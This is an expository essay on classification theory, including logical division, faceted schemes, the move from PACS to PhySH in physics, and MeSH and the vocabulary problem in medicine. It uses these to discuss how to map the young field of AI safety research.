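# Classifying a Young Research Field: Lessons from Classification Theory for Mapping AI Safety

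## What a classification of research is and what it is used for

A classification of research sorts scholarly work into named parts. Libraries classify books to shelve them, database companies classify journals so that readers can search by subject, statistical offices classify spending on research, and funding agencies divide their budgets among programmes named after subjects. The theory of how to classify research comes mostly from knowledge organization, a branch of library and information science. The theory takes its rules from logic, and sociologists have added studies of what happens once people use a scheme.

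*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) defines a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal) into which things can be put" so that bureaucratic or scholarly work can be done. More fully, a classification scheme is a set of classes made for some purpose, with rules for putting things into them. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, for example, a cataloguer gives a volume of Keats the number 820, for English literature, and readers who know the number can find it on the shelf. A field map is any list, tree, table or drawing that divides a research field into parts, with or without such rules.

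Bowker and Star call an agreed set of names a nomenclature, which is not enough on its own to make a classification scheme. Paris street names are an example. The streets are named after thinkers, trees, battles and politicians, and a visitor can't tell from a street which sort of name to expect.

### The parts of a scheme

Splitting a class into smaller ones requires a principle of division, the single characteristic by which the members differ. For example, dividing triangles by their largest angle gives acute, right-angled and obtuse triangles.

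A classifier who repeats the splitting and lists every permitted class in advance, with one place for each item, produces an enumerative hierarchy. The Association for Computing Machinery published one for computer science. In the ACM (1998) version, artificial intelligence has twelve numbered classes, from I.2.0, "General", to I.2.11, "Distributed Artificial Intelligence", including learning, robotics and vision. It also has I.2.m, "Miscellaneous", a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else.

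Residual categories are common even in large commercial schemes. Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, sorts its journals into 333 narrow fields. In *Are Scopus journal field classifications ever misleading?*, Thelwall and Pinfield (2023) found that 52 of these are not really fields, since each of 26 broad areas has one class for "all" of the area and one for "miscellaneous".

A facet is one independent dimension of description, with its own list of values. *Logical division*, in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), gives the example of a jeweller who lists rings by price and, separately, by gemstone, then describes any ring with one value from each list. The jeweller can combine these values to form classes such as "modestly priced diamond rings" when someone needs them. Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, compares this to building with Meccano.

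Whatever structure a classification has, its users also have to agree on words. A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of approved terms from which indexers must choose. The word "palm" can mean a tree or a part of the hand, so the list has a separate entry for each, which keeps papers on hands out of a botanist's search results.

### Three requirements, and how working schemes fall short

The method of dividing a class into subclasses goes back to Plato and Aristotle. Frické (2016), in *Logical Division*, takes the rules for doing it properly from a 1918 logic textbook. When a class A is divided into subclasses B₁, B₂, … Bₙ, three requirements matter most.

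- The subclasses must be mutually exclusive, so that no item belongs to two of them: Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j. A librarian who divides magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical breaks this rule, because mathematical magazines are scientific ones too.
- They must be jointly exhaustive, so that every item in A has somewhere to go: B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ = A. Mammals, birds, reptiles and fish do not exhaust the vertebrates, since frogs are left over.
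- Each act of division must follow one principle.

The third requirement protects the first. If someone sorts men into Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists, the classes may happen not to overlap for a while, but a French artist would belong to two of them. The London Education Classification, a published scheme, similarly mixed age, family relationship and occupation when it divided the people who receive education into teenagers, adults, older persons, parents and housewives.

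Exhaustiveness is the easiest of the three to obtain, and also the easiest to obtain in name only, because a classifier can always add a class for everything else. Dividing buildings into brick and non-brick, for example, covers every building, but a reader who knows only that a building is non-brick knows almost nothing about it. A scheme with a large residual category therefore leaves much of its subject undescribed, even though it covers every case.

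Bowker and Star list nearly the same properties for an ideal system: consistent principles, exclusive categories, and complete coverage. They report that no working system they had examined meets these requirements, and they doubt that any could. Librarians who follow the Library of Congress scheme still shelve rentable best sellers separately and lock up rare books, which adds a second sorting principle without changing any book's classification. Doctors disagree about whether a patient has a contested disease. People may also have reasons to leave a system incomplete. For example, a developer might prefer that nobody record a new species on a valuable building site.

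The history of biology suggests that more disciplined, better-trained classifiers would not avoid these failures. According to Frické, naturalists gave up logical division for living things around the middle of the nineteenth century, because the members of a species often each have most of a set of traits, with no single trait common to all. He finds that the method works well in mathematics and for classes that people invent for a purpose, such as bands of taxable income. Research topics seem more like species. Papers on "learning" resemble one another in method, vocabulary or motive, but it would be hard to name one property they all share. The three requirements cannot settle which of two imperfect schemes to use, but they are still a useful check, because an overlap or an oversized "miscellaneous" class usually means that somebody avoided a decision.

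### Five jobs for one map

A classifier has to ask what the scheme is for. Hjørland quotes a further rule from the logicians William Parry and Edward Hacker, that a classification should serve the purpose for which it was constructed. Gnoli (2025) describes a stronger, pragmatist view that real things can be grouped in many ways, none superior to the others. For example, botanists class both rice and bamboo as grasses, but there are agricultural and economic reasons to separate them.

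A map of a research field can have at least five purposes, which call for conflicting designs. The most familiar is finding papers. Someone searching wants everything on a narrow subject and little else, so the classes should be small and indexers should apply them consistently. Teaching newcomers instead requires a few broad classes in an order a beginner can follow, and a topic can appear twice without much harm.

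Editors and conference organisers use a classification to send manuscripts to qualified reviewers. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, asks authors to select one or more focus areas and uses these to match papers with reviewers. Overlap between categories is useful here because a paper with two labels can go to two kinds of expert.

An analyst who compares research output across countries or years wants categories that don't overlap, so that each paper counts once, and that stay the same from year to year. Funders also need firm boundaries when they divide money between programmes, or two programmes will pay for the same project while another project fits neither. Dividing money by category also gives applicants a reason to describe their work in whatever terms the budget uses.

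The subject categories of Web of Science, another large index of scholarly papers, suit one of these jobs but fail at another. Each paper gets the category or categories of the journal that published it. This works fairly well for a researcher deciding which journals to browse or where to send a manuscript. But France's Science and Technology Observatory, which prepares statistical reports for French universities, had to count papers by subject. *Impact of a reclassification of Web of Science articles on bibliometric indicators* (Lahatte and de Turckheim, 2024) describes what happened when the Observatory reclassified the papers.

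The observatory treated a paper's references as evidence of its subject. A program assigned each paper the most frequent category among the works it cited. The program ran this calculation three times in total, because the cited papers were changing category too, and then broke the remaining ties by rule. Among papers from 2010 to 2022, only 54% ended up in a category they had before. Biology grew by 28% and medical research by 16%, while computer science shrank by 16%.

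Reclassifying the same papers also changed national statistics. The observatory measures a country's specialization in a discipline by dividing the discipline's share of that country's papers by its share of the world's papers. A value above 1 means the country does more work in the discipline than average. China's figure for the social sciences rose by about a fifth, because Chinese researchers had been publishing a good deal of economics and management in journals of engineering, computing and earth science. Iran's fell by about a sixth.

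The second sorting is not necessarily the correct one. Lahatte and de Turckheim tested it on papers with at least 100 references, treating each long bibliography as an expert's grouping of related work. On a scale where 1 means that all of a paper's references share a single category, the average was 0.47 under the new scheme and 0.20 under the old. The gain is large, but the new scheme sorts papers by their references, so it was likely to do well on a test based on references. It also classifies papers rather than journals, so it is not much help to an author looking for a journal. The observatory took its method from Milojević's *Practical method to reclassify Web of Science articles into unique subject categories* (2020), which cites evidence that journal-level schemes may misplace almost half of all papers but says they might still be useful for broad overviews.

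### Why a young field is harder

Much of the sorting in an old field has already happened. Its journals have settled scopes, its textbooks divide it into chapters, and decades of its papers cite one another in clusters. People who want to map a young field have little of this to use.

AI safety is a young field of this kind. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) include in the field speculative theory about advanced systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for working out how a model arrives at its outputs and, increasingly, proposals for governing AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a risk to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems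 in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five technical problems. Alignment, a large part of the field, is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Governments now fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project and put total support at £27 million.

The field's terms are unsettled, including its name. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" only for unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. But the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, includes work on malicious inputs in its definition of AI safety. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), MacKinlay and Riedel announced a new periodical and acknowledged that the label "alignment" is broad and often contested. A reader replied that the journal's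 real subject was "theoretical AI safety". The reader's own research included AI systems that might be harmless for reasons other than sharing human values.

People also disagree about the boundaries of AI safety. ETO, for example, would include a study of racial bias in credit scoring, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that everyone should, since it aims to reduce harm from AI. *The Alignment Journal*, a new periodical, lists the societal impacts and ethics of AI among topics it is currently unlikely to review. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, has a separate class for ethics and fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members are expected to read, who collaborates with whom, and which researchers count as experts in public and political debate.

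Existing schemes do not settle the matter, because they predate the field or serve other purposes. The 2027 call for papers from ICLR, one of the same three conferences, has a single heading for "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" and a different one for interpreting what models have learned. These headings work for finding reviewers, but they would mislead anyone counting safety research, because the conference count found interpretability to be the largest part of the field, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers. Anyone who wants a number must therefore write their own definition and apply it to each paper. The country figures in ETO's *AI safety* page imply a world total of roughly 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024, while the conference count gives 585 for the same years. Much of that gap arises because the conference count covers three conferences instead of the whole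 English-language literature, but the definitions also differ, and the published totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

A young field also has few papers to sort. A classifier can infer classes from a large literature by seeing which papers cluster together, but the conference count found only 9 safety papers in 2019. Across all years to 2026, it found 9 on control, which means constraining AI systems that might behave harmfully, and 2 on the welfare of AI systems. Some of the missing work exists as preprints, reports and blog posts, which conference records do not cover. Statisticians also tend to merge small classes into larger ones. In the French re-sorting, quantum science and technology was left with only 449 papers, too few for reliable averages, so the observatory merged it into a branch of physics. New fields cite the older fields they grew out of, so a method that classifies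 papers by their references will often put new work in those older fields.

Waiting for more papers helps only to a limited extent, because each area's share of the field changes as they arrive. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area of AI safety in the conference count from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on deception by AI systems has since grown from almost nothing.

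## Physics: replacing a tree of codes with facets

Maintainers of an enumerative hierarchy must find one place for every new topic, which is hard in a field that keeps changing. S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972), an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, worked on this problem from the 1920s. His solution, facet analysis, is the best-known alternative. The American Physical Society (APS), which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, adopted a faceted scheme in 2016, after about forty years of classifying papers with a tree of codes.

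### Ranganathan's Colon Classification

Ranganathan complained that the Dewey Decimal Classification offered more than one place for many compound subjects. A book on the anatomy of flowering plants could go under plant anatomy or under the botany of flowering plants. Satija (2017), in *Colon Classification (CC)*, describes how Ranganathan found a solution in 1924, when he saw a salesman in a London department store build different toys from a single Meccano kit. He decided that a classifier could publish lists of basic concepts and leave librarians to assemble a number for each book. He tried this in the library of Madras University and published the system in 1933 as the Colon Classification.

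Other people had had similar ideas. Hudon (2020), in *Facet*, notes that Otto Kaiser built an indexing language from three categories (concrete things, processes and countries) at the end of the nineteenth century. Ranganathan made a bolder claim in his fourth edition, in 1952, that five categories were enough for every subject:

- Personality is the main thing a work is about, such as an organ of the body, a family of plants or a language.
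- Matter is the material of that thing or, in later editions, one of its properties.
- Energy is an action, process or problem, such as teaching, storage or treatment.
- Space is where it happens.
- Time is when it happens.

Personality is the hardest category to recognise, and Ranganathan recommended leaving it until last. A classifier first picks out time, then place, action and matter, and treats whatever remains as personality. Satija points out that this fails when a subject has more parts than there are categories.

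Glushko (2020), in *Faceted Classification*, gives the example of a book on research into curing tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays, conducted in India in 1950. The classifier starts with analysis, splitting the subject into medicine, which is one of the scheme's predefined main classes, and the lungs, tuberculosis, treatment, X-rays, research, India and 1950. The classifier looks up a code for each part. The next step is synthesis, which means joining the codes in the fixed order personality, matter, energy, space, time, with a punctuation mark before each to show its category. The result is L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5.

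| Part of the number | Meaning | Category shown by the punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| L | Medicine | Main class |
| ,45 | Lungs | Personality |
| ;421 | Tuberculosis | Matter |
| :6 | Treatment | Energy |
| ;253 | X-rays | Matter, second round |
| :f | Research | Energy, second round |
| .44 | India | Space |
| 'N5 | 1950 | Time |

Matter and energy occur twice because an energy term ends a round. After an energy term such as "treatment", the classifier can start a new round with terms that describe the treatment.

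Experts disagree about the categories in this example. Glushko counts the infected lungs as matter, while Satija lists organs of the body under personality, which matches the comma in the number. The sixth edition of the scheme treated diseases as energy, but the semicolon here marks tuberculosis as matter.

The order of the parts matters because a printed book can stand in only one place. Ranganathan's wall-picture principle puts first whatever the other parts depend on, as a mural depends on a wall. There can be no lung disease without lungs, so the organ comes before the disease. All the books on lungs then stand together, but a reader interested in tuberculosis has to visit a different shelf for each organ it affects.

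Few libraries use the Colon Classification today. Its notation has 74 symbols, and many librarians find its class numbers intimidating. By a favourable estimate, 24% of Indian libraries used it in the 1960s, but no new library is adopting it and no institution maintains it. Satija concludes that a scheme's survival depends less on the quality of its theory than on how well it is supported, and Dewey's scheme has had much more support. But Indian library schools still teach facet analysis, and online shops use facets to let customers filter goods by size, colour or price.

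### How many classes a tree needs

The arithmetical case for facets predates Ranganathan. Glushko traces it to the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who proposed describing any subject by five facets of ten terms each: the objects of study, the methods, the points of view, the uses of the knowledge and the ways of acquiring it.

Suppose that a scheme has k facets, with n₁, n₂, … nₖ values. A faceted classification needs one term for each value, or n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ terms. A tree that lists every combination needs n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ classes at its lowest level. For Condorcet's scheme these come to:

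- 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50 terms
- 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 classes

The difference grows as a field develops. When researchers invent an eleventh method, the editor of the faceted scheme adds one term, while the editor of the complete tree has to add 10,000 classes because the new method can occur with any combination of values from the other four facets.

The tree's editor also has to choose which facet to divide by first. There are 5! = 120 ways to order five facets, and each gives a different tree. Glushko's example is a shop that sorts its shirts by style and then by colour. A customer who wants a white dress shirt finds it easily, but one who wants to see everything in white has to look through every section. An online shop can let each customer start with whichever facet they like.

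This comparison exaggerates the size of real trees. Most of the 100,000 combinations would have no papers, and a sensible editor adds a class only when there are papers to put in it. The tree then stays much smaller, but somebody has to notice each new combination, decide where it belongs and give it a code, as physicists did for 35 years.

### PACS and the ten places for fullerenes

General library schemes did not help physicists much. Smith (2020), in *Physics Subject Headings (PhySH)*, observes that the Universal Decimal Classification gives sections 531 to 534 to mechanics, now a fairly minor research area. Condensed matter physics, which studies solids and liquids, makes up nearly half of basic physics research but gets only subsection 538.9.

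The editors of *Physical Review* therefore made their own lists. From 1923 they used an alphabetical index of fewer than 100 terms, and in 1964, when the journal published 1,873 articles, they introduced a decimal hierarchy that ran roughly from low-energy to high-energy phenomena. In 1970 the journal split into four along the hierarchy's main headings. These divisions remain, with solid-state physics in *Physical Review B* and nuclear physics in *Physical Review C*.

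The Physics and Astronomy Classification Scheme (PACS) came into use in 1975, after the American Institute of Physics and the publishers of a major abstract journal had negotiated a common system. It had ten top-level headings, and each further part of a code narrowed the subject. A physicist would read the code 72.10.Jp as follows:

- 70: condensed matter, specifically its electronic structure and its electrical, magnetic and optical properties
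- 72: electronic transport in condensed matter
- 72.10: electronic conduction in metals and alloys
- 72.10.Jp: thermoelectric effects

The label "thermoelectric effects" was not enough to identify the class. Code 72.20.Pa had exactly the same label, but under semiconductors and insulators.

Such repetition was common because the designers wanted one code to describe the full subject of a paper, so each narrow class had to combine several characteristics. PACS went through at least 23 versions and grew from about 1,600 classes to almost 5,300. Smith's best example is fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules that entered the scheme in 1993 and had ten classes by the last edition in 2010.

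| PACS code for fullerenes | Aspect that the class covers |
|---|---|
| 61.48.-c | Structure of fullerenes and related molecules |
| 68.35.bp | Structure of clean surfaces |
| 68.55.ap | Nucleation and growth |
| 71.20.Tx | Electron density of states and band structure |
| 72.80.Rj | Conductivity |
| 73.61.Wp | Electrical properties of thin films |
| 78.30.Na | Infrared and Raman spectra |
| 78.40.Ri | Visible and ultraviolet spectra |
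| 78.66.Tr | Optical properties of thin films |
| 81.05.ub | Fabrication, treatment and testing |

The codes mixed a material (fullerenes) with properties such as conductivity and with forms such as surfaces and thin films. Anyone who wanted all the papers on fullerenes had to know all ten codes, six of which had the same label, "Fullerenes and related materials". The order of division also varied. The thermoelectric codes put the material first and the phenomenon second, but most of the fullerene codes did the reverse, so a physicist could not predict which to look for first.

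According to Smith, few working physicists could remember even the codes for their own research. By the early 2000s they could also search the full text of papers, which removed some of the reasons for having codes, and the American Institute of Physics made the 2010 edition of PACS the last. The APS kept using it, but gaps soon appeared. *New Physics Classification Scheme Unveiled* (Conover, 2016) reported that PACS had no class for topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surfaces but not inside, which had become a busy research topic.

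### How PhySH works

The APS began serious work on a replacement, Physics Subject Headings (PhySH), in late 2013. It introduced the scheme in January 2016 and within months required authors to choose PhySH terms when they submitted papers. The journals mainly wanted to use the terms to send manuscripts to editors with the right expertise and to find referees. They cared less about readers' searches or automated indexing, so they needed terms that authors could apply without training.

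The basic unit of PhySH is the concept, a term such as "fullerenes" with a permanent identifier. The identifier lets editors reword a label without losing track of the papers that have it. Version 1.1.1, which Smith describes, had 3,079 concepts, grouped by discipline and by facet. The seventeen disciplines, such as nuclear physics and fluid dynamics, represent the professional divisions of physics. The five facets represent the role that a concept plays in a paper. An APS official told Conover that the facets were meant to separate the "what" from the "how".

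| Facet | Concepts in version 1.1.1 |
|---|---|
| Research areas | 1,622 |
| Physical systems | 846 |
| Techniques | 752 |
| Properties | 53 |
| Professional topics | 12 |

These numbers add up to 3,285, which is 206 more than the number of distinct concepts, because some concepts belong to more than one facet. The overlap between the top-level facets is still under 10%. Disciplines overlap far more, and their concept counts add up to 5,165, or about 1.7 disciplines per concept, because physicists in different disciplines often study the same systems and use the same techniques. For example, solitons (waves that keep their shape as they travel) belong to six disciplines. They also belong to two facets, because physicists study them both as a topic and as a kind of physical system.

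PhySH still has a hierarchy within its facets, but a concept can have several parents. This structure is called a directed acyclic graph. Each link runs from a broader concept to a narrower one, and following the links never leads back to the starting point. A concept means the same thing under every parent, whereas in PACS "thermoelectric effects" meant different things in different branches.

The scheme has changed since Smith described it. The American Physical Society's *PhySH Releases and Versioning* gives 2.6.0 as the current version. The society changes the first digit only when editors delete old terms or make some other change that could disrupt software, so it has made at least one such change since version 1.1.1. The overall design is much the same. Nguyen, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Subject Map for 130 Years of Physics*, still count 17 disciplines and over 3,000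 concepts, though some disciplines have longer names. "Quantum Information", for example, is now "Quantum Information, Science & Technology".

### Taking a PACS code apart

PACS code 73.61.Wp covered the electrical properties of thin films that contain fullerenes or related materials. In PhySH an author would describe the same paper with three separate concepts:

73.61.Wp → "electrical properties" + "fullerenes" + "thin films"

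A reader can then search for papers that have all three concepts. If P(c) is the set of papers with concept c, the search result is P(electrical properties) ∩ P(fullerenes) ∩ P(thin films). Leaving out the first concept gives everything on fullerene thin films, including their optical properties, which PACS put in 78.66.Tr. Librarians call this post-coordination because readers combine the concepts when they search, whereas the designers of PACS combined them in advance.

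Authors can also be more or less specific than the old code, because they may choose a concept at almost any level. For example, "thin films" has narrower concepts below it, such as "bilayer thin films".

This freedom explains why PhySH has no concepts called "other". PACS had many residual categories, such as 61.43.Er, "Other amorphous solids". Indexers usually assigned codes from the lowest level of the tree, so papers on unlisted kinds of amorphous solid needed a class at that level. That class covered less each time the editors added a sibling, and a paper with the code in one edition might belong elsewhere in the next. In PhySH the author uses the parent concept, "amorphous materials", which covers every kind, listed or not.

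The paper is then easier to find, but its exact subject is still missing from the record. Someone who sees only the label "amorphous materials" cannot tell a general paper from one about a material the vocabulary has no term for. A leftover class can also have a name that sounds like a proper subject. Roth (2026), a historian and sociologist, makes this point about arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before journals publish them. Its moderators can move a submission to "general physics", a category intended for papers unlikely to interest any specialist audience.

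### What the change cost

An author generally needs more terms to describe a paper in PhySH than in PACS. In theory one PACS code was enough, whereas the fullerene paper above needs three PhySH concepts. The practical difference may be smaller, because physicists often gave their papers several PACS codes. Conover shows one paper with three PACS codes and three PhySH concepts. The first PACS code covered solitons, vortices, tunnelling and several other topics, so a reader could not tell which of them the paper was about. The PhySH concepts were more exact: Bose–Einstein condensates, optical lattices and solitons.

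Using several terms creates another problem, because the terms do not show how they relate to one another. A paper that reports the electrical properties of copper films and, separately, the spectra of fullerenes in solution could be indexed under "electrical properties", "films" and "fullerenes". A paper on the electrical properties of fullerene films could have the same three terms, and a search for them would find both. Kwaśnik (2019), in *Changing Perspectives on Classification as a Knowledge-Representation Process*, counts this lack of guidance about how facets relate as a general weakness of faceted schemes.

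The number of keywords a paper receives can also affect whether people notice it. From 1963 the German research centre DESY published an index of high-energy physics papers, with keywords chosen by physicists. Roth reports that mainstream papers received more keywords and were therefore easier to find, while a paper with few keywords might look less relevant.

PhySH has no built-in subject order. An editor could sort by PACS code to arrange a table of contents from particles to condensed matter, but PhySH identifiers are meaningless strings of characters, which leaves only the alphabetical order of the labels. The editors sometimes choose labels that sort in the right order, such as "0-dimensional systems" and "1-dimensional systems", which start with numerals.

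Choosing the facets was difficult. PhySH originally divided techniques into computational, experimental and theoretical. Computational and theoretical techniques overlapped so much that the editors created a combined group, "theoretical & computational techniques". In version 1.1.1, two disciplines used the combined group while others kept the separate ones, so the scheme had four groups instead of three. Smith, who worked on data at the APS, thinks two groups would be enough.

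Other facets were inconsistent too. Only four of the 17 disciplines used "properties". In particle physics "symmetries" was a property, but in condensed matter physics the closely related "symmetries in condensed matter" was a technique, and "electrical properties" was a research area. Different groups of editors and consultants had worked on different parts of the vocabulary, and Smith cannot tell whether they intended these differences. Either way, a reader who filters by facet will miss papers.

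About 2.5% of the concepts the editors included, such as "leaves" and "kinesiology", had not appeared on any published paper by 2019, and about another 10% had appeared fewer than five times. Nearly all the unused concepts came from biological physics and soft matter, on which the *Physical Review* journals publish relatively little. The APS now asks people who propose a concept to show that dozens of papers a year would use it.

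The biggest drawback may be the loss of a common standard. Several publishers and indexing services had used PACS or something close to it. When PACS ended, the American Institute of Physics developed its own thesaurus for automated indexing, and the Inspec database already had a modified version of PACS. PhySH is free for anyone to use, but when Smith wrote, the APS was its only significant publicly known user, and a physicist who publishes elsewhere may never see it.

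### Labelling the older papers

Changing schemes in 2016 also left the APS with an archive that nobody could search by a single set of subjects. Authors had labelled 205,498 papers with PhySH terms, but another 550,685, going back to 1893, had PACS codes or no subject labels. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to assign PhySH terms to these older papers. For each batch of 50, they gave the model the titles and abstracts, the full PhySH vocabulary and 1,000 labelled papers as examples.

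They checked the method on 1,000 recent papers by comparing the model's labels with the authors' own. If D is the set of disciplines that the model chose for a paper and G is the set that the authors chose, the score for the paper is

F1 = 2|D ∩ G| / (|D| + |G|).

For example, if the model chooses two disciplines and the authors chose only one of them, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. The average score was 77.6% for disciplines and 80.9% for concepts, but the concept score includes partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, so the higher average does not show that concepts are easier to get right.

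These results are good enough for studying broad trends, which is how Nguyen and colleagues recommend using them. Accuracy on early papers is less certain because the test papers all date from after 2016. Physicists in 1910 used different words, and when an old paper had no abstract, the model could use only its title.

The new labels let the researchers follow a technique across all of physics. They added up the shares of papers on three computational topics, including Monte Carlo methods (calculations based on random sampling), and compared the total with that for three traditionally analytical topics. The computational group grew strongly in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. With a tree organised mainly by subject, they would first have had to find every branch where these techniques occurred.

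### When a tree is the better choice

A tree is still the natural choice for anything that has to be in one place, such as a book on a shelf or a talk in a conference timetable. A faceted scheme can also produce a single sequence, but only after someone fixes the order of the facets, as Ranganathan did, which restores much of a tree's rigidity.

A tree also suits analysts who need to count each paper once. *Physical Review* papers can have more than one discipline, so Nguyen and colleagues had to divide each paper equally among its disciplines before calculating shares. Papers often had several PACS codes, but the scheme's short list of top-level headings was convenient for statistics. *Taking census of physics* (2019) used these headings to define nine subfields and assigned more than a million papers to them, partly based on citations. Analysts can get the same convenience from a faceted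 scheme by using one facet with a few broad values.

In some subjects a tree also carries more information than a list of facet values. Kwaśnik gives the example of a female kitten. Anyone who knows that cats are mammals can infer that she will probably be able to bear live young and feed them milk when she grows up, because each class in a tree inherits the properties of the class above it. A list of facet values doesn't support this kind of inference unless one of the facets contains a tree.

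This advantage depends on experts agreeing on the classes and on which differences matter most. Kwaśnik therefore advises caution about using hierarchies in new fields, where knowledge is incomplete. Facets require less agreement because each can develop separately. But someone still has to choose them, and a poor choice is hard to correct later. For example, a traditional scheme that classifies musical instruments by material and by how they produce sound might not fit electronic instruments well.

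A tree is also easier to take in as a whole. A newcomer can see a subject's main branches on one page, whereas Kwaśnik notes that a faceted scheme may be hard to show in a single picture. A small collection may need only a plain list. In the 1960s the library of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sorted incoming papers under a few headings such as "detectors" and "accelerators". Visiting physicists could look through the list without learning a scheme first.

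Many designers put trees inside facets instead of choosing strictly between the two. PhySH, for instance, places "loop quantum gravity" under "quantum gravity" and lets authors combine concepts from different trees. This works best when the concepts within each facet form a hierarchy and the facets are largely independent. When two facets overlap as much as theoretical and computational techniques did, authors will disagree about which to use, and it is better to merge them.

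## Medicine: indexing papers with approved terms or free tags

A subject scheme works only if the people who label papers and the people who search for them use the same words. One doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", and a search for either phrase can miss papers that use the other. Medical librarians therefore give each concept one approved name and record its synonyms. Some websites instead let users label things with whatever words they like.

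### How often two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues at Bell Laboratories called this difficulty the vocabulary problem. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), they studied the words that people chose spontaneously in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. The group had described four naming tasks in more detail in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983).

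| Task | Participants | Probability that two people chose the same word |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs for correcting a typed text | 48 secretarial and high school students | 0.07 for 5 broad operations, 0.11 for 25 narrower ones |
| Descriptions of 50 common things | 337 university students | 0.12 |
| Categories for 64 second-hand items | 30 homemakers | 0.14 |
| Index words for 188 recipes | 24 cooks | 0.18 |

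If a share pᵢ of people use word i, the probability that two people choose the same word is p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². Suppose 30% of cooks would index a recipe under "chicken" and 10% would use each of seven other words. The probability of a match is 0.3² + 7 × 0.1² = 0.16, even though "chicken" is three times as popular as any other word.

A designer can improve on this by asking users first and adopting the most popular word. The researchers tested the idea by taking the most common word for each item from half of their data and counting how often it occurred in the other half. It matched 15% to 31% of the time, so even with a carefully chosen name, most people would use a different word.

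Expertise did not improve agreement. Eight of the cooks taught cooking classes, and when these experts chose words for other experts, they agreed only 11% of the time, compared with 32% for novices choosing words for other novices. Each figure comes from just four people, but the results don't support the usual practice of leaving an index to a specialist.

Training in librarianship may not be enough either. *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing* (Bates, 1996) describes a 1954 study in which 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books. They produced an average of 62 different headings per book, even though the correct heading for one book, *The Complete Dog Book*, was "Dogs".

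The Bell researchers proposed letting a system recognise many names for the same thing. According to the opening of their 1987 paper, reproduced in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (Durusau, 2010), this was a three- to fivefold improvement. But Brennan (1996) notes in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. Synonyms also made the words more ambiguous. In a program with 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

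Brennan's experiments suggest that people adopt a system's vocabulary if they see it. When users typed a question about someone's "college" and the computer asked whether they meant "school", they switched to the computer's word 94% of the time.

### What a missing synonym costs

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Suppose a database has 200 papers on heart attacks, of which 120 use only "myocardial infarction" in their titles and abstracts, 50 use only "heart attack" and 30 use both.

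| Search | Papers found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" | 50 + 30 = 80 | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| "myocardial infarction" | 120 + 30 = 150 | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Either phrase | 120 + 50 + 30 = 200 | 200 / 200 = 100% |

Someone who searches for "heart attack" gets 80 relevant papers and no sign that another 120 exist.

In *Measuring the Extent of the Synonym Problem in Full-Text Searching*, Beall and Kafadar (2008) tested 90 pairs of synonyms on the Yahoo! search engine to measure how many pages a search misses when it uses only one word of a pair. The more common word found about 88% of the pages on average, and the rarer word usually found far fewer. A search for "diaconate" missed 95% of the pages, while one for "deacons" missed only 9%. "Cooks" and "chefs" are about equally common, and searching for either word alone missed almost half the pages. Beall and Kafadar tested only single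 words with the same meaning, and they suspected that searches would miss even more pages with looser synonyms.

### How Medical Subject Headings work

The US National Library of Medicine traces its index to John Shaw Billings, who had struggled to find papers for a thesis on surgery for epilepsy. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* dates the start of his work on it to 1874. The library created its current vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), in 1954. It uses MeSH to index MEDLINE, a database most people search through PubMed. MEDLINE had over 32 million records in 2024 and gained more than 912,000 that year, according to *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a 2025 case study of indexing errors.

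MeSH is a thesaurus, which means a controlled vocabulary that also records synonyms and the relations between terms. An entry can have several parts:

- The preferred term, or heading, is the name that indexers must use, such as "Myocardial Infarction".
- Entry terms are synonyms and closely related terms that lead to the heading. A search under the heading can find a paper that mentions only "heart attacks".
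- Tree numbers show where the heading belongs in a hierarchy. A search for a broad heading also finds papers indexed under the narrower ones below it.
- Qualifiers narrow a heading to one aspect. For example, an indexer can add "drug therapy" to the name of a disease.
- A scope note defines the heading and helps an indexer choose between similar ones.

A MeSH heading can appear in several places in the tree, as a concept can in PhySH. MeSH qualifiers also work somewhat like a facet, because indexers can combine the same qualifier with many headings.

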